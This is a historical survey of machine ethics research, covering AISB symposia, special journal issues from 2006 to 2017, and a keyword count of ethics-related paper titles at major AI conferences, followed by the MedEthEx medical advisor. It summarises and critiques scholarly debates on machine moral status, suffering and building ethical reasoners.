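Gunkel raised the same objection to suffering as to consciousness. Animal ethics begins from Jeremy Bentham's question whether animals can suffer. Engineers have built Simroid, a robot for training dentists, which cries out when a student "hurts" it. Nobody can observe pain directly in Simroid, a dog or a friend, though most people would say that Simroid only seems to be in pain. Dennett had argued that no one can build a computer that feels pain because there is no coherent theory of pain to build it from. Gunkel inferred that people decide who counts morally rather than discover it, and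 are therefore responsible for that decision.

He quotes Mark Coeckelbergh, who also spoke at the symposium, in support. On Coeckelbergh's "social-relational" view, people give a being moral consideration within their dealings with it, so that consideration can change as the dealings change. Someone who lives with a robot for years may come to treat it differently from someone who has only seen one in a factory, and there may be no neutral standpoint from which to correct either.

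Torrance argued against Coeckelbergh in his paper and wrote that he had no space for Gunkel's points. He held that a being's moral status depends above all on whether it can consciously experience satisfaction or suffering. An antique table left out in the rain may "suffer" in some sense, but not in a sense that matters to the table. It may be very hard to establish whether a robot suffers, but physicists also find it hard to establish what would prove that dark matter exists, and nobody thinks that dark matter exists only relative to a society.

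He then imagines a conference of robots in the year 2112. Some delegates argue that there is no objective fact about whether humans have feelings, and that the answer depends on the customs of robot society. A human in the audience would find this absurd. People know that they enjoy things and suffer, and they would want the robots to treat this as a fact. Torrance concludes that people should likewise treat whether robots have feelings as a question of fact.

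The example works well against the claim that there is no fact about whether something has feelings, but it does less to show how anyone could find out. The human listener is certain because she has feelings of her own, but the robots cannot look into her mind, just as people cannot look into a robot's. Torrance suggests that scientists should identify the bodily features that make feelings possible in animals and look for analogous ones in machines. They would first need to know which differences between a nervous system and a computer matter, which is much of what the two sides were arguing about.

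If Torrance is right, a society could be kind to robots that feel nothing and cruel to robots that feel a great deal, and be mistaken in both cases. On the social-relational view, it is hard to say what the mistake would be. This seems a serious problem for that view, since many slaveholding societies had customs that gave some people no moral standing, and those customs were wrong at the time.

### Should people build such machines?

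In "Patiency Is Not a Virtue", Bryson thought that both sides were asking the wrong question. In her view, a society can treat almost anything as a moral subject if it chooses, and people decide what robots are like, whereas they have to accept animals as they are. She asked instead whether people ought to build robots to which they would owe something, and argued that they ought not to.

Bryson supports her view that ethics changes with circumstances by describing an experiment on yeast. One strain uses up resources to make enzymes that digest food outside the cell, where any neighbour can absorb it, and another strain lives off the digested food. The "altruists" make too much enzyme and the free riders too little, but a mixture of the two uses the available food best, and the proportions can shift quickly when conditions change. Bryson suggests that human societies may also need more public-spirited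 behaviour at some times than at others. Her case against making robots into moral patients doesn't depend on the yeast experiment.

In making that case, she considers humans first. The main benefit she sees for them is that creating something with moral status feeds their egos. She allows that in the long run it might also be a simpler way to control very complex machines. But customers might spend on a robot what their children or parents need, and citizens might blame a robot for deaths in war that a politician had caused. As for the machines, she argues that no robot is worse off if designers never build robots that compete for resources, long for status or fear injury, because a robot that nobody designs has no interests to frustrate.

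Bryson answers two objections. One is that people who mistreat humanlike robots may become crueller to humans and animals. Her reply draws on the Principles of Robotics, which she and Whitby helped write and which the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder of research, adopted in April 2011. The fourth principle forbids designers to exploit vulnerable users with robots that hide their machine nature. The drafters found it the hardest to word, since toy and therapy robots work by seeming alive. They settled for requiring that the buyer can look up how the robot's "mind" works, for instance on the internet. This helps a hospital that buys a therapy robot more than a patient with dementia who uses it.

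The other objection is that useful intelligence may be impossible without pain and social ambition, since every known intelligent animal evolved with them. Bryson had seen no proof of this, but wrote that if any appeared, people should stop, take advice and then decide through laws and social norms how much agency to permit.

Her position is attractive because people can act on it before they settle what consciousness is, but it doesn't escape that question entirely. She says designers can stay agnostic about machine feelings as long as they avoid "motivation systems encompassing suffering", but they would have to know which systems those are. Her confidence that no existing AI system suffered was reasonable for the chess programs she had in mind. A designer whose system learns its own motives from experience would have less reason for such confidence. The policy also works only if nearly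 everyone follows it, because one company selling robots that suffer would confront everybody else with the question Bryson wanted to avoid.

Not all contributors shared her caution. Mark Waser argued in a poster that safety requires people to recognise self-improving machines as moral patients and agents. Another poster, Ruffo's *The robot, a stranger to ethics* (2012), seems from its title to take the opposite view.

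### From the symposium to the journal

Philosophers could use the Birmingham proceedings to try out unfinished work. Johnny Søraker of the University of Twente said in a footnote that his paper was work in progress, presented for feedback "in line with the IACAP tradition", and asked readers to be charitable. The paper is about whether humans and machines are similar enough to deserve similar treatment. Søraker observed that people often answer such questions inconsistently. Researchers who experiment on animals assume both that animals are like humans, since otherwise the results would be useless, and that they are unlike humans, since otherwise the experiments would be wrong.

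Gunkel and Bryson edited a 2014 issue of the journal *Philosophy & Technology* on machine morality. In their *Introduction to the Special Issue on Machine Morality* (2014), they say they selected the articles competitively from the papers presented in Birmingham.

At least four of the 17 contributions, counting posters, appear in the issue, *Machine morality* (2014). Its page numbers leave room for about three more, so the journal probably printed somewhat under half of the contributions. Basl kept his title, Søraker altered his, and Torrance changed "The Centrality of Machine Consciousness to Machine Ethics" to "Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics". Coeckelbergh's "Who Cares about Robots?" grew from three pages in the proceedings to a 17-page article on the moral standing of machines.

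This selection was much stricter than the first one in March 2012, and authors had longer to prepare for it. Søraker's paper was no longer a draft when it appeared in the journal.

### Other AISB symposia, from 2000 to 2018

AISB took up the subject long before the Birmingham congress, with a symposium in 2000 on AI, ethics and "(quasi-)human rights". There Bryson proposed a "Humanoid Agent-builders League" (HAL). John Barnden, who edited the proceedings, was AISB's vice-chair by 2012 and co-chaired the programme of the congress. In late 2008, Wallach and Allen posted the call for another AISB symposium on the subject, "Killer Robots or Friendly Fridges". Torrance, Robert Clowes and Ron Chrisley edited the proceedings of a symposium on machine consciousness at the York convention of April 2011. In his paper there, Torrance asked whether a super-intelligent AI would necessarily be super-conscious.

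Coeckelbergh, Torrance and Aimee van Wynsberghe ran the next large symposium, on machines in medicine and care, at Goldsmiths in London on 3 and 4 April 2014, with funding from EUCogIII, a European research network. According to AISB's *CFP*, submissions were due on 13 January. In their introduction, *Machine ethics in the context of medical and care agents* (2014), the organisers count fifteen papers, from Britain, the rest of Europe and the United States. Doctors and nurses already follow codes on consent, privacy and avoiding harm, and the organisers expected people to demand the same of machines that do similar work. They left open when a machine should share the blame for a bad outcome.

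Discussion of robot carers at Goldsmiths made the Birmingham dispute more concrete. One argument against such robots is that caring requires real feelings, which robots lack. A paper there replied that what matters is how those present behave towards vulnerable people and respond to them, so a robot without feelings could still take part in a caring environment. This is plausible for some nursing tasks, such as noticing that a patient is cold, but less so when a patient wants someone to be sorry that she is dying. Other speakers discussed whether Paro, a robot seal that hospitals and care homes give to people with dementia, demeans them or helps them, and what it means to trust a surgical robot. Gunkel spoke instead about caring for the robots.

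Parthemore, by then at Eindhoven, organised "Assessing Agency, Moral and Otherwise: Beyond the Machine Question" for the 2018 convention in Liverpool. It was one of ten symposia that year; others covered computer games, cyber-security and emotion in social media. In 2012 he and Whitby had called the question of machine agency a red herring, and in his announcement in AISB's *Accepted Symposia* he made this view the starting point for all participants. They were to ask what makes anything an agent, and what makes some agents moral, whatever their origin.

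Someone who decides what moral agency requires before looking at machines is less likely to choose requirements that happen to include or exclude them. But people who own robots, or whom robots injure, cannot wait for a general theory of agency. The proceedings, which AISB (2018) again published separately for each symposium, contain six papers in about twenty pages. Bryony Pierce asked whether agency and responsibility are relevant to machine ethics, and Irina Zudina returned to an older question, arguing in two pages that advanced AI has moral status.

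## Special issues of philosophy, ethics and cognitive science journals, 2006–2017

Machine ethics had no journal of its own between 2006 and 2017. Philosophers could send papers to a general journal, but the editor might not know anyone able to referee them. Special issues avoided this problem. Someone from the field would propose a theme and, if the editor in chief agreed, become guest editor, write the call for papers, find referees who knew the subject and write an introduction. The journal had to commit only one issue to the theme.

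The *Philosophy & Technology* issue on machine morality grew out of a symposium in Birmingham and came out in 2014, well over a year after AISB's call for papers of 20 October 2012. Submissions were due by 10 January 2013. Referees then had two months, authors had until 1 June to revise, and the guest editors promised the final versions to the editor in chief for 1 July. The symposium's organisers had allowed two weeks for choosing abstracts. Anyone could answer the journal's call, but all the published articles came from the symposium. Perhaps few others submitted, or perhaps speakers who had already heard objections from an audience sent better papers.

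Many special issues started from a meeting. After AISB's symposium "Killer Robots or Friendly Fridges" in April 2009, Heriot-Watt University's *Call for papers* invited articles on the public's understanding of AI for an issue of *AI & Society*. Guest editors can also invite contributors directly, which is quicker but makes the contents depend more on whom the editors know. Either way, the issue can't be printed until the last article is finished. Susan Leigh Anderson's article on Asimov's laws started as a symposium paper in November 2005, then appeared online in March 2007 and in print in 2008.

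### *AI & Society*, April 2008

Anderson's article appeared in "Ethics and artificial agents", an issue of *AI & Society* edited by Steve Torrance. The journal covers a wide range of subjects. Earlier issues in the same volume dealt with smart clothing and Japanese weblogs, according to *AI & Society, Volume 22, 2007/2008*, a contents list in the computer science bibliography dblp.

Torrance's two-page *Special issue on ethics and artificial agents* (2008) introduces seven articles. His selection covers how to build moral machines, whether they could have moral or legal status, and whether people would listen to them. At least five of the articles grew out of papers from the 2005 AAAI symposium in Arlington. Anderson and Selmer Bringsjord kept their titles, and Wallach, Allen and Smit changed theirs only slightly. David Calverley combined his Arlington paper on the legal status of machines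 with one he had given the same year at an AISB symposium on machine consciousness. Torrance rewrote his own paper. Calverley's and Torrance's arguments, which the Andersons' magazine issue had left out, thus reached a journal for the first time.

In *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents*, Torrance renames his position the Organic view and argues that computers are unlikely ever to have feelings, however clever they become. He thinks moral agents need "empathic rationality", and that a system without feelings can't exercise it. This requirement may be too strict, since courts hold many people with very little empathy responsible for what they do. Torrance says only that the view may be wrong and that machine ethics should take it seriously.

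Calverley starts from the fact that "person" and "human" mean different things in law. A corporation is a legal person, so a legal person need not be a living thing. He then considers two attributes a machine might need, autonomy and intentionality (as ordinary people understand it when they explain someone's behaviour). He concludes that a machine with both could be a legal person, at least in theory. The comparison with corporations is limited, however, because a corporation acts through people whom a court can fine or imprison. If a machine acted by itself, there might be no such people, and the court would need another way to enforce its judgment.

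Blay Whitby is the only author in the issue who cannot be traced to the Arlington report. His title, "Computing machinery and morality", echoes Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", in which Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with the more manageable one of whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation. Whitby similarly replaces the many questions about moral machines with the question of under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgement from a machine.

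Whitby answers that in some circumstances they would. Developers had already tried to introduce systems that advise on patient care and on who is entitled to social benefits, and even systems that give ethical advice to medical staff. He therefore thinks the practical problems are urgent, but he insists that the existence of such systems is no evidence that they are good. People might trust a computer partly because it seems free of prejudice, but he says that in practice computers carry their designers' prejudices.

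The replacement question fits some cases much better than others. A doctor can reject a program's advice, but a person whose benefits a computer has stopped may have no such choice, and whether she "accepts" the judgement makes little difference to her. Whitby acknowledges that people are rarely free to choose which moral judgements to accept, because authority, religion and other people's expectations limit them. He sets this aside to keep the argument clear, but this lack of choice is a large part of the worry about the benefits system.

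### Robots among people, 2006 and 2010

In December 2006, while the Arlington authors were still revising their papers, the *International Review of Information Ethics*, a journal in Germany's information ethics community, published an issue on robots from the perspective of the people who live with them. A spam filter had nearly kept some contributions out of the issue by classing them as sexually discriminatory and blocking them without warning anyone. In *On IRIE Vol. 6*, Capurro, Hausmanninger, Weber and colleagues (2006) ask who would have been responsible if nobody had noticed and the authors had been left out, and whether the filter could count as a moral agent.

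The editors had called for work at three levels. The first was about the effects of robots on people's lives. The second was about design, for example whether engineers model the relation between robot and user on master and slave, carer and infant, or owner and pet. The third was about why people want robots at all and which values they hope to realise with them. None of this requires a robot to reason morally. The peer-reviewed articles covered robots in education, entertainment and war, among other subjects, and the editors added a dialogue between an engineer and a philosopher.

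John Sullins nevertheless wrote about moral agency. Sullins separates being a moral agent from being a person and gives three requirements for a robot to be an agent:

1. It is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators.
2. Its behaviour can be explained only by ascribing to it a disposition or "intention" to do good or harm.
3. It behaves in a way that shows an understanding of its responsibility to some other moral agent.

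According to Sullins, a robot that meets all three requirements would have moral rights as well as responsibilities. The second requirement is hard to apply because people need different explanations. A nurse may be able to explain a hospital robot's behaviour only by saying that it wants to help, while the engineer who has its code can explain the same behaviour without mentioning wants. Unless Sullins says whose explanation counts, the robot could be an agent for the nurse but not for the engineer.

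In 2010 the journal *Interaction Studies* published a debate about robot nannies in volume 11, issue 2. Noel and Amanda Sharkey wrote a 30-page article called "The crying shame of robot nannies", 18 individuals or groups commented on it, and the Sharkeys replied. Because the commentators were all responding to the same article, readers could see where they disagreed more easily than in a normal special issue. Judging by the titles, much of the argument was about children's attachment to their carers and the risk of psychological damage. Joanna Bryson thought that robot nannies probably wouldn't do much psychological damage, and Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse thought it too early to worry, while Whitby called such robots "oversold, unregulated, and unethical". Wendell Wallach asked whether applied ethicists are naysayers or problem solvers. The issue also contains an ordinary research article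 on measuring attention to different parts of a face, so the debate was likely to reach people who study behaviour and perception.

Other cognitive science journals seem to have published machine ethics research mainly as single papers. The clearest example is a 2010 article in *Topics in Cognitive Science* by Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen, who applied Franklin's general model of the mind to moral decisions. The model was meant to describe humans as well as machines, so it suited the journal.

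### *Ethics and Information Technology*, September 2010

In late 2006, *Ethics and Information Technology* published an article by Deborah Johnson, who argued that computer systems are moral entities but not moral agents, and another by Bernd Stahl, who proposed ascribing "quasi-responsibility" to them. Anthony Beavers edited the journal's special issue on machine ethics, "Robot Ethics and Human Ethics" (September 2010), which has eight articles and three reviews of Wallach and Allen's book. Moral Machines' *Special Issue of ETIN* (2010) gives the contents and the opening of the editorial but doesn't mention a conference behind the issue.

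Beavers wanted to show that machine ethics can teach people about human ethics. Machine ethicists often said so, and he admitted that it could sound like an afterthought. He argued that engineers cannot build anything from a vague intuition, so they need an exact account of how moral decisions work. A working machine would show one possible way to make moral decisions, but it would not prove that humans decide that way. However, if nobody can turn a moral theory into specifications that work in a machine, there is strong reason to believe that the theory is false, or at least unworkable.

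The last step goes too far. Engineers can fail because they lack good sensors, enough computing power or a program with common sense, and none of these failures counts against the moral theory. Many utilitarians also offer their theory as an account of what *makes* an action right, and don't recommend that anyone calculate consequences before acting. They could keep the theory even if no machine can do the calculation. Beavers has a stronger case when he calls a theory unworkable, because someone ought to be able to use a theory that is meant to guide decisions.

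From their titles, only two of the eight articles seem to be mainly about building something that makes moral decisions or learns to make them. Wallach's *Robot minds and human ethics* (2010) called for a comprehensive model of moral decision making, and Peter Danielson described a platform for learning about ethics. Sullins asked whether robots could be more ethical than humans on the battlefield, Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est wrote about soldiers who fight from a desk, and Yvette Pearson and Jason Borenstein defended robot carers as a source of freedom. Kevin Warwick discussed robots with biological brains.

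Mark Coeckelbergh wrote the remaining two. In "Moral Appearances" he considers the objection that morality depends on emotions, which robots lack. On this view, a robot that only followed rules would resemble a psychopath and might be dangerous for the same reason. Coeckelbergh replies that people never observe one another's emotions directly but rely on faces, voices and behaviour, and that human morality works on that basis. If a robot could learn to produce the right appearances, people might be able to include it in their moral life in much the same way.

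This is convincing about how people get along from day to day. But appearances are useful between humans because they usually go with a disposition to act. A friend who looks sorry for a patient will probably also come back tomorrow, and the patient relies on that. An engineer can give a robot the sorry look without the disposition to come back, so the patient could infer much less from the look. She would need separate evidence of what the robot is likely to do.

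### *Topoi*, 2013

Marcello Guarini, whose neural network had been part of the Arlington meeting, edited the next of these issues, for the philosophy journal *Topoi*. He wanted to introduce philosophers to both the practical and the reflexive motives for machine ethics. The issue was prompted by conferences marking Turing's centenary in 2012. It contained five articles and a review by Cristiano Castelfranchi of Turing's 1950 paper.

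Guarini and Paul Bello had run a symposium at the Birmingham congress the year before, though Guarini does not trace the articles to one meeting. Bello and Bringsjord gave a paper there on a machine that attributes responsibility, and their *Topoi* article covers a closely related subject. They argue that research on how people decide who caused an outcome could help engineers build machines that understand such judgements. The article could also lead to a more realistic psychology of moral reasoning, so Guarini attributes both motives to Bello and Bringsjord.

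Gregory Reed and Nicholas Jones explore whether a metric of evil is possible, hoping it could help with military decisions. The Andersons' medical program could learn from an ethicist's answers, but a source of agreed answers for war would be much harder to find. In his own article, Guarini uses neural networks to rethink what makes two moral cases similar. In the fifth, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox argue for safety engineering.

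Thomas Powers wrote on whether a computer could be a moral agent without being a moral patient. Philosophers readily accept that something can be a patient without being an agent. A baby is a patient because it is wrong to hurt it, but it isn't an agent because nobody can blame it for anything. But philosophers usually assume that every agent is also a patient. Adults, the only clear examples of agents, can all be wronged. Powers suggests that this may be true only of humans and that some computers might be agents without being patients, even if traditional ethical theories don't allow for them.

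Torrance had worried about the same possibility in 2005, using the example of a computer that decides whether a ski slope is safe. Powers's suggestion would be convenient, because people could hold the computer to moral standards and still switch it off without wronging it. But it conflicts with Sullins's view that any robot that qualifies as an agent has rights. It is also hard to say what holding the computer to a standard would involve. People blame and punish one another partly because these things hurt and so change behaviour, but they wouldn't hurt a computer that is not a patient. Its owners could correct it like any other faulty machine, and it isn't clear what calling it an agent would add. Yampolskiy and Fox avoid the problem by treating the machines they discuss as neither agents nor patients.

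### *Minds and Machines*, 2017

By 2017 the public was worrying about AI in a way it had not in 2005. In their editorial, *Minds and machines special issue* (2017), Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge trace their issue to a project with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds research on making AI beneficial, and to a workshop they had organised at the AI conference IJCAI in New York in July 2016. The editorial came out sixteen months after the workshop. The editors wanted to collect work on the ethics of AI in general and in particular fields such as finance and law, and they regarded human control over machines as critical. They published four articles.

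Only Kyle Bogosian wrote about putting ethics into a machine. He begins with disagreement about which moral theory is right and what to do in particular cases, a problem that had troubled the field from the start. Following the philosopher William MacAskill, he proposes that the machine give each theory a credence, a number for how likely it is to be correct, and use these credences in a vote among the theories, so that the programmer does not have to pick one.

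Suppose a patient has refused a pill and a care robot has three options. In a simple vote of this kind, the robot could rank the options under each theory, giving two points to the best, one to the second and none to the worst. It would then multiply the points by its credence in that theory and add up the total for each option.

| Option | Theory A (credence 0.40) | Theory B (0.35) | Theory C (0.25) | Total |
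|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Remind her again | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The robot reminds her again, although under the theory it considers most likely it should tell the doctor. A second reminder is not the worst option under any theory, so it wins the vote as a compromise. MacAskill's actual procedure is more complicated, but this example is enough to show that people who disagree about theories will also disagree about the credences. A second vote to settle those would need credences of its own. Bogosian accepts that there will be errors and argues that there is no alternative.

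Boddington and colleagues answer that keeping a human in the loop is a familiar one. They also object that the method assumes, as if ethics were a science, that there is a correct moral theory to find. Many philosophers reject that assumption. Choosing fairly between people with different theories may be a political problem rather than a moral one. A method based on adding up numbers also suits consequentialists, who are used to trade-offs, better than people who think certain acts are never allowed.

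The last objection seems the strongest. In a vote, an absolute prohibition becomes a low score, which enough other points can outweigh. Keeping a human in the loop works well for the care robot, because a nurse can decide about the pill within the hour. It works less well for the trading programs in Michael Wellman and Uday Rajan's article, because they buy and sell faster than any person can follow, so someone has to decide in advance what they may do.

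Wellman and Rajan chose finance because regulators struggle to tell legitimate innovation from market manipulation even when humans do the trading. Some of the rules depend on what a trader intended, and it is hard to say what would count as an intention in a program. Ugo Pagallo had a similar difficulty with criminal guilt, although strict liability in contract and tort, under which someone pays for harm without being at fault, could be extended to robots fairly easily. He was interested in the special zones the Japanese government had set up for testing robots, where lawmakers can see what goes wrong before they write general rules.

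Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson attribute much of the public fear of AI to the word "autonomy". People hear that a machine is autonomous and imagine it has a human being's freedom. Verdicchio and Johnson call this "sociotechnical blindness", because it hides the people who design, install and maintain the machine. They argue that stories about a future superintelligence often give it nearly magical powers to act in the world without anyone's cooperation. The editors reply that many people were worried instead about unjust decisions by algorithms already in use, a worry that does not depend on any mistake about autonomy.

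### How many authors came from Arlington?

AAAI's contents page for the 2005 symposium report lists titles without authors, but later citations and acknowledgements identify the 18 people who wrote 13 of the 19 papers. The table shows how many of these 18 people wrote for each special issue, excluding editorials and book reviews.

| Special issue | Articles | Authors | Authors also in the 2005 report |
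|---|---|---|---|
| *AI & Society*, 2008 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| *Ethics and Information Technology*, 2010 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| *Topoi*, 2013 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| *Minds and Machines*, 2017 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

These are minimum figures because authors are missing for six papers. Sullins, for example, may have written the paper on the "ambiguous ethical status of autonomous robots", which would raise the 2010 figure to two. Wallach and Bringsjord each appear in two of the special issues, so the last column's twelve appearances represent ten people.

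The community was small in 2008. Torrance thanks sixteen people by name at the end of his article, including all seven other authors in his issue. Several of the same people also wrote for *The Conscience Of The Machine* in the popular magazine Philosophy Now, where Powers explained Kant's ethics for computers and the Andersons described their programs.

The two high figures come from the two issues whose guest editors had been in Arlington, and both editors included an article of their own. Without those articles the figures would be six of seven and three of seven. The other editors are not among the 18 and presumably knew different people. Someone new to the table may also have worked in the field before. Danielson had published *Artificial Morality* in 1992, and Johnson wrote for the Andersons' anthology in 2011. The column is therefore not a record of the community growing and then dissolving.

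An author list also omits everyone whose paper the organisers or editors rejected, such as Bill Hibbard in 2005. No list of rejected submissions exists for the special issues, and there is no way to tell how many people read the articles.

Eight of the 18 appear in none of the four issues. Six of them had worked on papers about working or proposed software: Michael Anderson, Chris Armen, Konstantine Arkoudas, Bruce McLaren, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki. The other two, James Moor and Christopher Grau, are philosophers. This split is roughly what one would expect, since computer scientists had less to gain from an article in a philosophy journal, but eight people are too few to prove it.

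### From moral reasoners to the ethics of AI

The subject seems to have changed over the four issues. In 2008 at least three of the seven articles were about how a machine could make or advise on moral decisions. By 2010 most of the space went to war, care and the standing of robots. In 2017 only Bogosian wrote about how to build a moral machine, which the editors presented as one approach among others to controlling AI.

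Some of this change comes from looking only at these four issues. Peter Asaro was already writing about military robots in the 2006 issue of the *International Review of Information Ethics*, where he doubted that truly autonomous moral agents were achievable in the foreseeable future. In January 2008, three months before Torrance's issue, *AI & Society* published an issue on the ethics of robotics, with articles on caregiving robots and on who is responsible for what a learning robot does. Gill and Tamburrini (2008), in *Guest editorial*, trace it to a workshop of ETHICBOTS, a two-year research project. Torrance thanks the project's group at his own university, so the two groups of researchers knew each other. Roboethics and machine ethics had separate issues of the same journal in 2008, and Beavers covered both in a single issue two years later.

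Some roboethicists thought the change of emphasis was overdue. In November 2009, Moral Machines (2009) published an announcement of a book on ethics and robotics whose editors considered questions about human dealings with robots "theoretically less ambitious, but practically more important" than the creation of moral machines. They had a point about timing, since hospitals and armies were buying robots that did no moral reasoning. But the two sets of questions were related. To decide whether it may use an autonomous weapon, an army needs to know, among other things, whether the weapon can distinguish soldiers from civilians and hold its fire.

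The names for the subject also changed. In 2013 Guarini expected "machine ethics" and "robot ethics" to remain common for at least the near future, because major presses had just published anthologies under both titles. He added that other terms might eventually replace both. Boddington and colleagues called their issue "Ethics and Artificial Intelligence".

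## How little reached the main AI and machine learning conferences

By 2017 machine ethics had filled a symposium report, a magazine issue, an anthology and several journal issues, but very little of the research had appeared in the proceedings of the leading AI and machine learning conferences. Nobody has counted the machine ethics papers in those proceedings, but a count of ethics-related words in the titles gives a rough idea of how few there were.

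### A search through 110,108 titles

In *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) searched the titles of 110,108 papers published between 1981 and 2017. Slightly more than half, 59,352, come from six conferences: AAAI's main conference and IJCAI, which cover the whole of AI; NIPS (now called NeurIPS) and ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences; and ICRA and IROS, the two leading robotics conferences. The remaining 50,756 come from journals and magazines in AI and general computer science.

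The team looked for 28 words. Some are obvious, such as "ethics", "ethical", "moral" and "morality". Others concern society more broadly ("employment", "law", "privacy", "rights", "security", "sustainability"), and a few are more surprising, including "sentient" and "fooling". The words came from a World Economic Forum list of ethical issues, an article on teaching AI ethics, a Royal Society report on machine learning, and the call for papers for the first AAAI/ACM conference on AI ethics.

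The team shortened its first list by dropping words that were mostly used in other senses, such as "social", which usually appeared in "social networks", and "control", which at a robotics conference nearly always means a control system. They then removed by hand any remaining matches that had nothing to do with ethics.

A search for two sets of technical words provides a comparison. The "classical" set has long-established terms such as "planning", "reasoning" and "learning", and the "trending" set has newer or fashionable ones such as "deep learning" and "self-driving". At the four AI and machine learning conferences, the trending words peak in the late 1980s, during an earlier wave of work on neural networks, and climb again from the early 2010s. The ethics words do not rise much with them. The gap is even larger at the robotics conferences.

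The change in titles over time is more informative than the size of these gaps, because "learning" is bound to be common in titles at a machine learning conference, as "robot" is at a robotics conference, and no ethics word could be as common. Within a few years, enough researchers moved to new techniques to change the wording of paper titles across whole conferences, but there was no similar movement towards ethics.

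### The totals for 2005 to 2017

Prates and colleagues give the number of matches for each conference and year. Adding up their figures from 2005, the year of the Arlington symposium, gives these totals:

| Conference | 2005–2010 | 2011–2017 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| IJCAI | 6 | 29 | 35 |
| NIPS | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| ICML | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| ICRA | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| IROS | 13 | 2 | 15 |
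| All six | 39 | 91 | 130 |

The two machine learning conferences had 18 matches in total over thirteen years, compared with 19 papers in the report of the 2005 symposium, which lasted one weekend.

AAAI had the most matches, about four a year. The four AI and machine learning conferences together went from 18 matches in the first period to 85 in the second, and Prates and colleagues see growing interest at AAAI and IJCAI. But the conferences also grew, and the share of AAAI titles containing ethics words fell from 1.7% in 2008 to 1% in 2017. The 2017 share was 1.1% at IJCAI, 0.7% at ICML and 0.4% at NIPS.

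At the robotics conferences the number fell from 21 to 6, although these conferences are by far the largest of the six and the robotics society had had a roboethics committee since 2004. Prates and colleagues call the robotics figures inconclusive, which seems right because a difference of a dozen or so titles would remove the decline.

Research journals printed little more. *Artificial Intelligence* has 10 matches for the same thirteen years, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* has 7.

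The published tables contain some odd entries. IJCAI has a "1" for 2010, with no percentage beside it, but the conference met only in odd-numbered years at that time. The total of 35 leaves this entry out. For AAAI in 2004, the table gives two matches and an average of one match per paper, which would mean that nearly every title that year was about ethics. ICML has no figure for 2013, although it met that year. The journal table shows ethics words in almost a third of the 1992 titles in one group of IEEE journals, but the text of the paper puts the highest frequency for journals at 8%. None of these entries changes the conference totals much, but they are a reason to treat all the totals as approximate.

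### What a match is worth

Most of the matches are probably not about machine ethics. The keyword "privacy" would match a paper on training a model without exposing patients' records, "security" would match one on detecting intruders in a network, and "fooling" would match papers on tricking image recognition systems. All of these have some bearing on ethics, so the team had no reason to remove them by hand, but none is about a machine that takes ethical considerations into account. The paper gives no breakdown by keyword, so it is unclear how many of the 130 matches came from "ethics" or "moral" and how many from "privacy".

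The list also omits "fairness", "safety" and "transparency", which are among the most common words in later work on AI ethics. The count is therefore too high for machine ethics, though it may be too low for ethics in general.

The titles from Arlington can test how well the search finds machine ethics papers. Eight of the 2005 papers have a successor in the 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. Seven of the eight symposium titles contain a word from the list, and the exception is Christopher Grau's paper on utilitarian robots. Only five of the eight magazine titles do, because Thomas Powers replaced "Deontological Machine Ethics" with "Prospects for a Kantian Machine" and Selmer Bringsjord's team changed "ethical" to "ethically", which is not on the list. So a search of titles seems to find most machine ethics papers, though it can easily miss a third of them. It may also count some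 twice, because the figures are for matches and the Andersons' symposium title contains both "ethics" and "ethical".

This gives a rough upper limit on the number of machine ethics papers at the machine learning conferences. If all 18 matches at NIPS and ICML were machine ethics papers, which is very unlikely, and the search missed three papers for every five it found, there would have been about 29 such papers in thirteen years, among several thousand others. By comparison, the ethics track of the Birmingham congress had 30 contributions in one week.

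A paper can discuss ethics in its abstract without mentioning it in the title, so Prates and colleagues checked how often a keyword in the abstract also appeared in the title. Among papers whose abstracts they had as text, the figure was 11.53% for ethics words and 8.71% for technical words. Counting titles therefore misses most papers of both kinds, but it misses a larger share of the technical ones. The team concluded that counting abstracts would make ethics look even rarer compared with technical subjects.

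The team also reported that only 11.53% of ethics words in abstracts reach the title, so a search of abstracts should find roughly nine times as many matches as a search of titles. Yet when they searched the abstracts of AAAI and NIPS papers, they reported almost no difference, with peaks of about 1% and 0.4% towards the end of the period, the same as the figures for titles in 2017. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. If the 11.53% figure is right, many more authors mentioned an ethical issue in passing than the titles suggest. That would be some evidence of their awareness of ethics, though a sentence about privacy in an abstract doesn't make a paper a contribution to the subject.

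The count also leaves out workshops. Prates and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that ethical issues had still been absent from the main tracks. Their table contains 130 matches, so "rare" would be fairer than "absent". They suggested that the leading conferences might give ethics its own track alongside the technical ones.

### MedEthEx at the 2006 applications conference

At least one paper plainly about machine ethics appeared in the proceedings of a leading AI conference during the field's first year. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) presented *MedEthEx: A Prototype Medical Ethics Advisor* in Boston that July, eight months after the Arlington symposium. The venue was Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence, a conference that AAAI holds together with its main one. The two shared a volume of proceedings, and the paper is on pages 1759 to 1765. Because its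 subtitle contains the word "ethics", it may well be one of the two matches for AAAI in 2006.

The paper was in the emerging applications track, which did not require evidence that anyone was using the program. The paper presented the program as help for health care workers facing an ethical dilemma. The program's duties come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose four principles are respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice. MedEthEx uses the first three. Justice largely concerns sharing resources among patients, and the program advises on one patient's refusal of treatment at a time.

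Under the rule that MedEthEx learned, the doctor should always accept a fully autonomous refusal. For other refusals, the advice depends on what the patient stands to suffer or lose:

| Harm from accepting the refusal | Significant benefit lost | Slight benefit lost | No benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Some | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| None | Try again | Accept | Accept |

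These nine cases and the nine with a fully autonomous refusal make up the 18 that the program can represent.

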